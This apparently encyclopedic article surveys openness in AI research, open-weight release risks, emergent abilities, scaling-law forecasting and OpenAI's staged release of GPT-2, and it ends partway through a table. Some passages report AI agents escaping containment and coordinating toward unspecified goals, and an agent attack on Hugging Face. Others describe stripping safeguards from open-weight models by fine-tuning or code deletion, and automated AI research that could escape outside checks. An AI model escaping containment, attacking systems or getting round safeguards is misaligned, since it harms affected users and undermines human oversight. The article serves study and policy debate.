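# Open scientific and computational research and concern about unpredictable AI progress

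## Open research and the worry about unpredictable progress

Open research means giving everyone access to the products of scientific work. In artificial intelligence (AI), those products include papers, computer code, training data, and trained models. Many AI researchers regard this sharing as part of what makes their field a science. Some of them also think that AI systems are gaining abilities in ways nobody can foresee, and that some of what the field publishes could do serious harm. These researchers have to weigh the value of openness against the risk of harm whenever they decide how much of their finished work to release.

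### What can be open

A paper is open access when anyone can read and use it without payment or permission. Researchers can also publish an experiment's code and data. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A model has open weights when anyone can download them, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data or code.

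An open-source AI system is one that anyone may use, study, modify and share, with enough of its code and data information available to rebuild something similar. The idea comes from the free software movement, where, as Lawfare explains, "free" refers to what users may do with a program and has little to do with its price. A formal definition for AI has existed since October 2024, but according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, people still understand openness in AI inconsistently, and many models are labelled "open". Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, described a range of access from sharing everything to sharing nothing, with open weights "in the middle, more or less".

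Computing power is harder to share than code or data. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but the specialised chips that train large models (GPUs) are expensive, and while one group is using a chip, another cannot. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a researcher who complained that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs and the costs". A laboratory that has open code and data but cannot afford the chips can read how a large model was trained but cannot repeat the training.

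Scientists value each of these things partly because openness lets them check one another's work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list the code, training data and trained model among the things other groups need to replicate a result. Openness also lets people build on existing work. Bengio said that his own group uses the leading open-weight models for its safety research. A free model can also reach a university or a country that could never afford to train one, and Bengio credited open weights with a "sharing of power". A further argument, based on liberty, would hold even if openness did nothing for science. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* argues that models communicate ideas, so a legal limit on sharing them restricts the freedom of researchers and developers, though the essay grants that this freedom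 is not absolute.

### The boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*

In April 2018, machine-learning researchers showed their firm support for open access by protesting against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that would charge its readers, announced by Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers. On the last Saturday of the month, researchers released a petition whose signatories promised not to submit papers to the journal, review for it or edit it (Retraction Watch, 2018). By Monday, more than 2,000 people from universities and industry had signed, according to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018).

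Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote the petition. In the text, which the university hosts, he reminded readers that the editorial board of the *Machine Learning Journal* had resigned together in 2001 to found a journal that was free for readers and authors. The board had wanted access "at a cost that excludes no one". Dietterich wrote that virtually all the field's major outlets now charged nothing to read or publish. The signatories saw "no role for closed access or author-fee publication" in the future of their field. The mention of author fees matters because many open-access journals charge authors instead of readers. Dietterich's aim, as quoted by infoDOCKET (2018), was "to lower the barriers to research progress" for scientists with few resources.

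The publisher's spokeswoman also said that open access was "simply not a viable option" for many, for example because researchers in some regions could not pay author fees, as Matthews reports in *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field*. That is a fair objection to author fees, but the signatories had rejected those too and could point to free venues that already worked. Because those venues existed, they gave up little by boycotting. The dispute was entirely about money. The paywall would have kept out readers without a subscription, and it had no safety purpose. The norm of openness had not yet been tested on work that might itself be dangerous to publish.

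### Three worries, and releases that nobody can recall

People who call AI progress unpredictable may be thinking of the next model's capabilities. Developers train a model on a general task, such as predicting text, and learn much of what it can do only by testing it afterwards. People disagree about how far these capabilities can be forecast. Unforeseen behavior is also part of the concern. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio discussed recent incidents in which agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped their containment and "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified".

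The speed of progress is a separate matter. Bengio said in his 2025 talk that after ChatGPT appeared he realised "things were moving a lot faster than my colleagues and I had anticipated". He also showed a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the length of task that the best systems could complete was then doubling about every seven months. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line. Such progress is fast and fairly regular, but someone who expects it to continue may still be unable to predict which skill will appear next.

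Even if a published model's abilities were fully known and never grew, someone could use it in a way its makers had not considered. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that users can adapt open-weight models for almost anything, "from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack".

These worries call for different remedies. More testing before release helps with unforeseen capabilities but does little to stop a determined criminal from misusing a capability the tests have already documented. If the problem is speed, institutions and defenders need time to catch up. Controlling who gets access mainly helps to limit misuse.

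Open weights make all three harder to manage because nobody can recall the weights after release. Under structured access, where people use a model through a service that the developer runs, the developer can watch for abuse, fix faults or shut the service down. Once the weights are public, there are copies on machines the developer does not know about. Bengio pointed out that a user can delete the lines of code that contain safety conditions, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples) to remove its safety training. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the Centre for Future Generations already counts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed.

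So a dangerous ability that testers discover a month after release stays in circulation. A model that looked harmless at release remains available as other people's tools and techniques improve, so the developer has to judge a fast-changing future from present evidence. A developer who learns of a harmful use also can't stop it by closing the user's account.

A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, which makes withholding look safer than release. But delay may also do harm that is hard to undo, especially if a few companies use the time to entrench themselves. The permanence of a release also has scientific value, because a researcher with a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whatever the developer has since done with it.

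### Openness and prudence in the Montréal Declaration

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found this conflict in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. Under its principle of democratic participation, AI research "should remain open and accessible to all", but under its principle of prudence, "it is prudent to restrict open access and public dissemination" when misuse of a system is highly probable and endangers public health or safety.

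The prudence principle recommends a restriction only after someone has shown that misuse is likely. This condition fits poorly with the worry about unforeseen capabilities, because a person who does not know what a model can do cannot show this. Bengio instead holds that the combination of "extreme severity and unknown likelihood" justifies the precautionary principle, under which one limits an action before anyone has proven the harm. Two people could therefore accept the same facts about a model and reach opposite decisions, because one treats ignorance of the odds as a reason to publish and the other as a reason to wait.

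Whittlestone and Ovadya examined why people disagree about when researchers should publish, without trying to settle the question. They suspected that fundamental values explain less of the disagreement than the intensity of the debate suggests. Someone who holds openness as a basic principle will reject any restriction, but Whittlestone and Ovadya argued that most other people differ over one of three more specific matters.

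People disagree about the risks of publishing AI research, whether restricting it works, and how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive. Malicious actors may misuse published research, but restriction can give "a few wealthy research groups and nations" disproportionate control over the technology. Restriction may also fail, because if the motive to build something is strong enough, another group will probably build and release it anyway. Still, even a short delay may give people time to prepare defences, which is why computer-security researchers commonly warn the maker of a faulty program before they tell the public. People who expect far more dangerous systems soon have reason to develop careful publication habits now, on models that hardly warrant them, while those who think such systems are a long way off have reason to see the same habits as a burden with no benefit.

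Of these questions, the one about efficacy seems the most open to evidence. When a laboratory has withheld something, one can check how long others took to reproduce it and how anyone used that time. The 2019 paper had little such evidence to draw on. It dates from the months after OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating model, and it cites that decision mainly to show how quickly researchers disagreed about it.

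Whittlestone and Ovadya also questioned the idea that a laboratory must choose between publishing and keeping silent, since it can vary what it releases, when, and to whom. Researchers already do this, often for commercial or practical reasons. Few groups publish a system that others can run without changes, and many leave out details needed for straightforward replication. The field lacked an accepted procedure for these decisions. Biologists had specialist bodies that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security had organisations that handle the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that comparable institutions in AI could give legitimacy to decisions to withhold research and could stop laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. They considered moving the assessment to the start of a project, as medical ethics boards do,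 but recognised that this would be difficult because much AI research produces general abilities with many possible uses.

Their paper treats misuse by people as the central danger of openness. It has much less about harm that a model causes without anyone intending it, which has since become one of Bengio's main concerns.

### Bengio, Lessig and LeCun

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work that underlies modern AI. He sees both benefits and dangers in open-weight models and makes little attempt to reconcile them. He says these models speed up research, including safety research, and spread power, but in 2025 he said that as they gain dangerous capabilities, it becomes "impossible to prevent bad actors from using them". His objection applies to very powerful frontier models, which he thought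 nobody had yet released, and leaves plenty of room for other kinds of openness. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which FAR.AI lists among his publications, describes 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer and calls for openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights.

Bengio has since grown more alarmed about the pace of AI development. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, a February 2026 interview, he said that risk management is falling behind the technology and complained that the use of AI to build monopolies or hold on to political power gets too little attention. Later, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for a slowdown and wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. That would make the question of what to publish much less urgent, but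 few developers have shown much willingness to go that far.

Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, founded Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences that let authors share their work freely, but he worries about open AI model weights. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024) quotes an article in which he weighed what people can learn from open weights against the risk of misuse and concluded that "At some point, that risk is clearly too great." In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he more bluntly compared such a model to a free bomb that nobody has a sure way to defuse. Yet in the same interview he said that poorer countries will get access to AI only if open-source projects provide it. He saw no conflict between the two statements, arguing that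 people can believe in free software without believing that every risk should be open to the world. He said his worry might ease with, among other things, chips that have a built-in off switch and safeguards that users cannot remove from downloaded weights.

Yann LeCun rejects the worry. As chief AI scientist at Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, he said that "the future has to be open source", according to the same Transformer article. He does not think that today's systems pose a catastrophic risk, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, a Romanian report from early 2026. He has also worked on Tapestry, a project whose aim, quoted in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, is for a worldwide consortium to train a shared model from which each country could build one that it owns. LeCun and Bengio thus both want to avoid concentrated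 power, though Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, calls LeCun a friend whose views on some of these issues are very different from his own.

Lessig and LeCun disagree less than their language suggests. Like LeCun, Lessig thought the models available when he spoke were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but he feared their successors. In Whittlestone and Ovadya's terms, the two men differ mostly about future needs. The 2026 incidents that Bengio discusses strengthen his case that systems already act in ways their makers did not intend, but they are weaker evidence against open weights. For example, some of the reports he links to cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which ran under OpenAI's own control.

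### What surveys of researchers have found

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a serious discussion of the ethical implications before a paper comes out; 20% agreed strongly and 39% somewhat. Respondents favoured sharing, but how strongly depended on what was being shared. While 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. On the whole, they thought the field should encourage sharing code and training data too, but not require it. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

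If 84% hold one view and 59% another, at least 43% must hold both. That figure is approximate because each respondent saw only some of the questions about sharing, but it is enough to show that many researchers in 2019 supported both openness about methods and review before publication. The norm behind the boycott was strongest for papers and much weaker for models.

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a similar gradient in a survey on whether conferences should publish the reviews that papers receive. Over 90% of respondents wanted at least some openness, but only 33% supported releasing the reviews of every submission, and about 27% supported releasing every rejected manuscript.

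In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed the largest sample, 4,260 AI researchers. They first published results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and a majority thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. The survey did not define "open source", so some supporters may have meant downloadable weights and others full access to code and data. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities, which build few of the largest models and have much to gain from free access to them.

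Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that the same researchers were divided on speed, with four in ten disagreeing that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29% agreeing. When the survey asked for their greatest worry, nearly a quarter mentioned malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. Only 3.4% named existential risk and 1.6% the speed of development, while 1.0% feared that progress might stall. Asking only for the greatest worry leaves out whatever people rank second, which helps explain why so few named speed when many opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. The published figures do not include how many of those who wanted open models also wanted slower progress. Tech Brew adds that the answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they reply. According to Bengio, those models broke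 through barriers many years sooner than he and others had expected.

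## Emergent abilities and missed forecasts

Bengio's remark that reasoning models arrived years early shows that one researcher was surprised. How predictable AI progress is in general depends on what researchers try to predict. They can forecast a language model's average error quite accurately before training it, but they are much worse at forecasting how well it will do a particular task. Their forecasts of the pace of progress vary with the measure they choose and the years of data they use.

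### How a scaling law works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The model's loss is the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this average error from the model's size, its data and the computing power used in training. In a simple version, a model with N parameters (another word for weights) has a loss of (N/c)^α, where α is negative and researchers estimate both c and α from small models. If α were −0.1, a model ten times larger would have about 79% of the loss. The formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can train several small models and extend the line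 to predict the loss of a large model before building it.

Scaling laws fit measured results very well. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compared model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. Increasing all three in proportion improves the model predictably, while a shortage of any one limits the improvement. The paper also pointed out that scaling laws make it less risky to spend money on a large model, because the developer knows roughly how much better the model will be on average, though not what it will be able to do.

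A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while its ability at one task jumps, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model predicts. Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one token in every hundred thousand. A model that went from guessing each digit at random to getting every digit right would lower its overall loss by only about 0.00002, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day.

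Their examples come from models of 2020 to 2022. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with up to 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the one with 280 billion scored 60%. When a Google model doubled in size, the share of its programs that solved the assigned problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

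### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph of score against model size, performance stays close to chance up to some threshold size and then rises well above chance.

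In one of their cases, the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, which beat chance without the major changes they had proposed. GPT-3's developers had seen no improvement with size and drawn a reasonable but wrong conclusion about what more scale would do.

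Methods of using a model can also be emergent. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, helped only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more, so someone who had tried it on small models would have seen no benefit and dropped it.

The thresholds are not fixed, however. Three-digit arithmetic appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but only at 68 billion in LaMDA, a Google model. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because its training data was better. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, until another group did something similar with 11 billion. Small models may later gain abilities that only large ones have today, so a developer can't assume they will stay safe.

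### The metric argument

Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a model can improve smoothly while its test score jumps, if the test gives no credit for partial success.

If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. The middle column below applies to a scorer who counts mistakes, and the last column to one who accepts only perfect answers.

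| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, the model's per-token accuracy rises by 19 percentage points and its whole-answer accuracy by 79. The effect is stronger at lower values of p. With p at 0.50, a model gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. A researcher who plots the scores will see an ability that is absent in small models and present in large ones, although p has risen steadily.

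Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves. They tested it on GPT-3 models with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, instead of how many answers were perfect, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance.

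Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They had checked six tasks and found that loss on the correct answer improved even in small models whose scores hadn't. They thought scoring only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer for errors to accumulate in. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring also creates jumps, because a model gets no credit while its probability for the right option rises, then full credit once that option overtakes the others. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

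They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure would be less striking if most of the tests used those measures anyway, so the rescoring experiments are better evidence. They then made image-processing networks show "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh enough score.

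### What survives the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models seem to be products of the analysis, but they did not rule out that models can have such abilities. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a computer program with one wrong line may not run. If a model's reliability on each step rises smoothly but the share of its programs that work jumps, the jump is what matters to someone who wants a working program, including someone who wants to use it in an attack. In such cases the strict score measures what people care about.

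The argument offers a way to make better forecasts, by measuring per-token accuracy, p, in small models, extending its trend and calculating the chance of a fully correct answer. But small errors in p lead to large errors in the forecast. For a 100-token answer, p of 0.99 gives a 37% chance of complete success and p of 0.98 gives 13%, so an error of one percentage point changes the result by a factor of nearly three. The method also works only for tasks where p follows a smooth curve, and before release developers know only some of the tasks that people will try.

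*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a later review of this literature, concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a different source of surprise, found in an experiment with Pythia, a family of small open models. The researchers compared ten copies at each size that differed in their random seed, the arbitrary number that determines a model's starting weights. On a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, some copies at the smallest sizes learned the skill and others never did, so the researchers could not have predicted whether a given copy would learn it from its size and data alone. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten copies learned it, but at different moments in training. Larger models learned earlier on average.

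### Predicting task scores from smaller models

Since 2025 several groups have tried to predict scores on particular tasks directly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores followed a linear scaling law closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment's setup could completely change the trend, so a developer whose scaling law fits one version of a test well can't be sure it will fit another.

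Forecasts can be better under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that loss corresponds to ability as long as the training data stays the same. However, developers change their data from one generation of models to the next, so both findings are of limited use for forecasting a new model's abilities.

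*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a simple formula to predict task scores, because some scores rise with scale, others level off and a few get worse. The researchers trained the network entirely on intermediate versions of models that people had shared on Hugging Face, so the method depends directly on open research. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

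Tasks on which every small model scores zero seem the hardest to forecast, because the scores show no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving small models varying amounts of help and recording how their accuracy rises. The researchers then fit one scaling law to both model size and amount of help, and use it to predict how a larger model would score with no help. Even models that scored almost nothing without hints improved smoothly as the hints increased. A law fitted only to the unaided scores overestimated the larger model's score. The researchers hope that safety teams could use such laws to anticipate the size at which models acquire dangerous abilities.

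This is progress against the strongest form of the 2022 claim, that emergence is unpredictable in principle. But it covers only existing tests, often fairly easy ones. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier forecasting methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, the kind of reasoning people want the newest models for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Bengio chairs, says researchers cannot yet determine whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast. It also describes how models abruptly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, an improvement that a forecast based on model size alone would have missed.

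### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

The contrast between smooth averages and abrupt individual results also appears in measures of the whole field. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year after April 2024, and a later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gave 14. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. A forecast that extended the trend in 2025 would have been close, but one made the same way in early 2024 would have been too low, because Epoch found that progress after April 2024 was about 90% faster than before.

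Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments that humans can solve completely, has not been so steady. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. At its usual rate, the index would have risen seven or eight points in those six months. If an environment requires a long run of correct moves, the effect shown in the ten-token example may explain part of the jump, but anyone who thought in March that models were far from solving these tasks was still wrong by September.

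On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models. The higher score also matters for judging what a model can do, because only the software around the model differed. A safety test that uses ordinary tools may therefore underestimate what a skilled user could get from the model.

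### Doubling times and expert forecasts

METR's measurements, which Bengio showed in his 2025 talk, make progress look more regular. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The estimated doubling time of this horizon depends on the starting date of the fit. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

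These differences compound, so the trends give very different forecasts when extended from 320 minutes, METR's value for Claude Opus 4.5 in that release.

| Data used for the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 3.6 times | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 6.9 times | about 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17 times | about 1,570 hours |

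At 40 hours a week, the forecasts range from less than two weeks of work to about nine months. A longer series is less sensitive to a few unusual models, but a shorter one responds faster if the trend has changed, and the data alone are not enough to choose between them. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Other estimates from 2026, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, put the doubling time at around four months. Testing newer models can't easily settle the matter, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model had already reached that limit by spring.

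Experts have tended to forecast slower AI progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), judged in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Yet in its survey that spring, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The survey's definition required a system to outperform most top professionals in almost every mainly non-physical job, so fast progress on benchmarks does not refute those dates.

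If forecasters always predict AI progress later than it happens, they can correct for this by moving their dates earlier. Such an error is less troubling than errors in both directions, and it suggests that some of the surprise at AI progress comes from people ignoring trends that others had already plotted. Even with corrected dates, forecasters would not know which dangerous skill comes next.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts that AI capabilities will improve across many specialised fields by 2028 to 2030, though experts disagree about how much and when. According to the report, simple extrapolation predicts research-level performance in specialised sciences within a few years, but such forecasts are uncertain.

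### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

All these extrapolations assume that the conditions behind past progress will continue. On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper about how those conditions might change. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

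GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, a process it calls an intelligence explosion. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do that work as well as experts, a company could run many copies at once and add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those systems would help build better successors, which would do the next round of research even faster.

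They cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of its research and development that AI does with only light human supervision rises from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Stan reports that, on "some tentative extrapolations", by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. The step from 26% to full automation is the weakest part of the evidence. The remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate, and if people still have to do a tenth of the work, that tenth limits the overall speed. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors themselves regard an explosion as far from certain and say that shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and slow training runs, among other things, could prevent it.

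For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about the risks and timing of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and about whether such a loop is possible at all.

The paper calls for government auditors inside the leading AI companies, and for companies to report how fast their capabilities are growing and how much of their research AI does. It also suggests that companies run automated AI research in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection. Officials would then learn more about the work, while the wider scientific community might see less of it. The paper also warns that a small lead could become a decisive one, which makes secrecy dangerous because a company or state could use it to escape outside checks.

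### Withhold or publish

People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Some would withhold a model whose abilities are not fully known, because a release that looks harmless may prove harmful later. Their best evidence comes from Ganguli and colleagues, who write that a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do, even after training. Chain-of-thought prompting and the two ARC-AGI-3 results also show that people keep finding ways to get more from a model they already have, including one that its developer can no longer withdraw.

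This argument holds only if withholding keeps the ability out of circulation long enough to matter. The work of Wei and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that, since other groups reproduced in much smaller models what had seemed to require great size. The developer must also use the delay to look for hidden abilities, and its staff must be able to find what thousands of outsiders would have found. Finally, harmful surprises must outweigh useful ones. Ganguli and colleagues found both kinds. Their models worked as simple recommendation systems, and they also used models to predict which defendants would reoffend, a task they thought nobody should give to a language model. Bengio's precautionary argument doesn't depend on this comparison, but it does require the worst surprise to be extremely severe.

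Withholding also does little about harm that begins inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face began there, and the feedback loop described in the September 2026 paper could run entirely on models that no outsider has used.

Others want to publish because more observers catch surprises sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues complained that scientific progress can suffer when researchers cannot examine models and their outputs. They could check the claims about GPT-3 because anyone could send it questions, and those about LaMDA because its answers were available through BIG-Bench. They could not check PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla in the same way. None of these tests required downloadable weights, so they are better evidence for giving researchers access than for releasing everything. The Pythia experiment and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* make a stronger case for full release, because both relied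 on versions of models saved at different stages of training.

The case for publishing depends on enough observers looking for dangerous abilities, finding them before people who intend harm do, and reporting them. It also depends on someone being able to act on the reports. The maker of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, so protection has to come from other measures, such as repairs to the computer systems the model could attack.

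## The staged release of GPT-2

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for nine months. During that time it released smaller versions one at a time and asked outside researchers to study the full model. This compromise between publishing the model and withholding it departed from the company's original promise to publish.

### A promise to publish

When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit research company, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Its founders already thought AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might arrive. They wrote that the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest, but they didn't suggest that such an institution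 might have to publish less.

That qualification came later. OpenAI promised on an early version of its "About" page, when it had about 60 staff, not to keep information private for private benefit. But in the long term, it expected to set up formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety reasons.

People working on AI safety disagreed about how open AI development should be, as Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016). She cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in a journal in 2017. Bostrom asked whether openness speeds up AI in the near term and whether faster AI is good. Publishing existing code spreads it quickly, but the effect of openness over a longer period is less clear. A company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in finding new ones, but open laboratories waste less effort on duplicate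 work, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom thought that one laboratory becoming a little more open would plausibly speed progress, but that the effect of a rule pushing every developer towards openness was ambiguous. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term.

Bostrom worried more about the long term. If several developers are close to building superintelligent AI and can see each other's code and science, none of them has a comfortable lead. Any of them might then skip a safety measure that would slow development or reduce performance, for fear of losing the race. On the other hand, openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. Bostrom wrote that whether openness is good overall may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today gain if the benefits come sooner, but for the many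 more who might live later, a delay matters much less than whether a catastrophe happens. He thought openness about safety methods and developers' goals was plausibly good for both groups.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter took a similar position. OpenAI still published most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce that publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. To reduce the danger of a race, it also said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter gave no test for deciding when a concern was serious enough to justify withholding research.

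### Four models in nine months

OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications*, published on February 14, 2019, introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could write a coherent page or more, though a user usually needed a few tries to get a good passage. On subjects that its training data covered well, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water. It could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way, without specific training for those tasks.

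OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It also feared uses it could not yet anticipate. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding these things would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications of such systems.

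At this point OpenAI had no timetable for releasing the rest, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release", and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million.

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released | What it still withheld from the public |
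|---|---|---|
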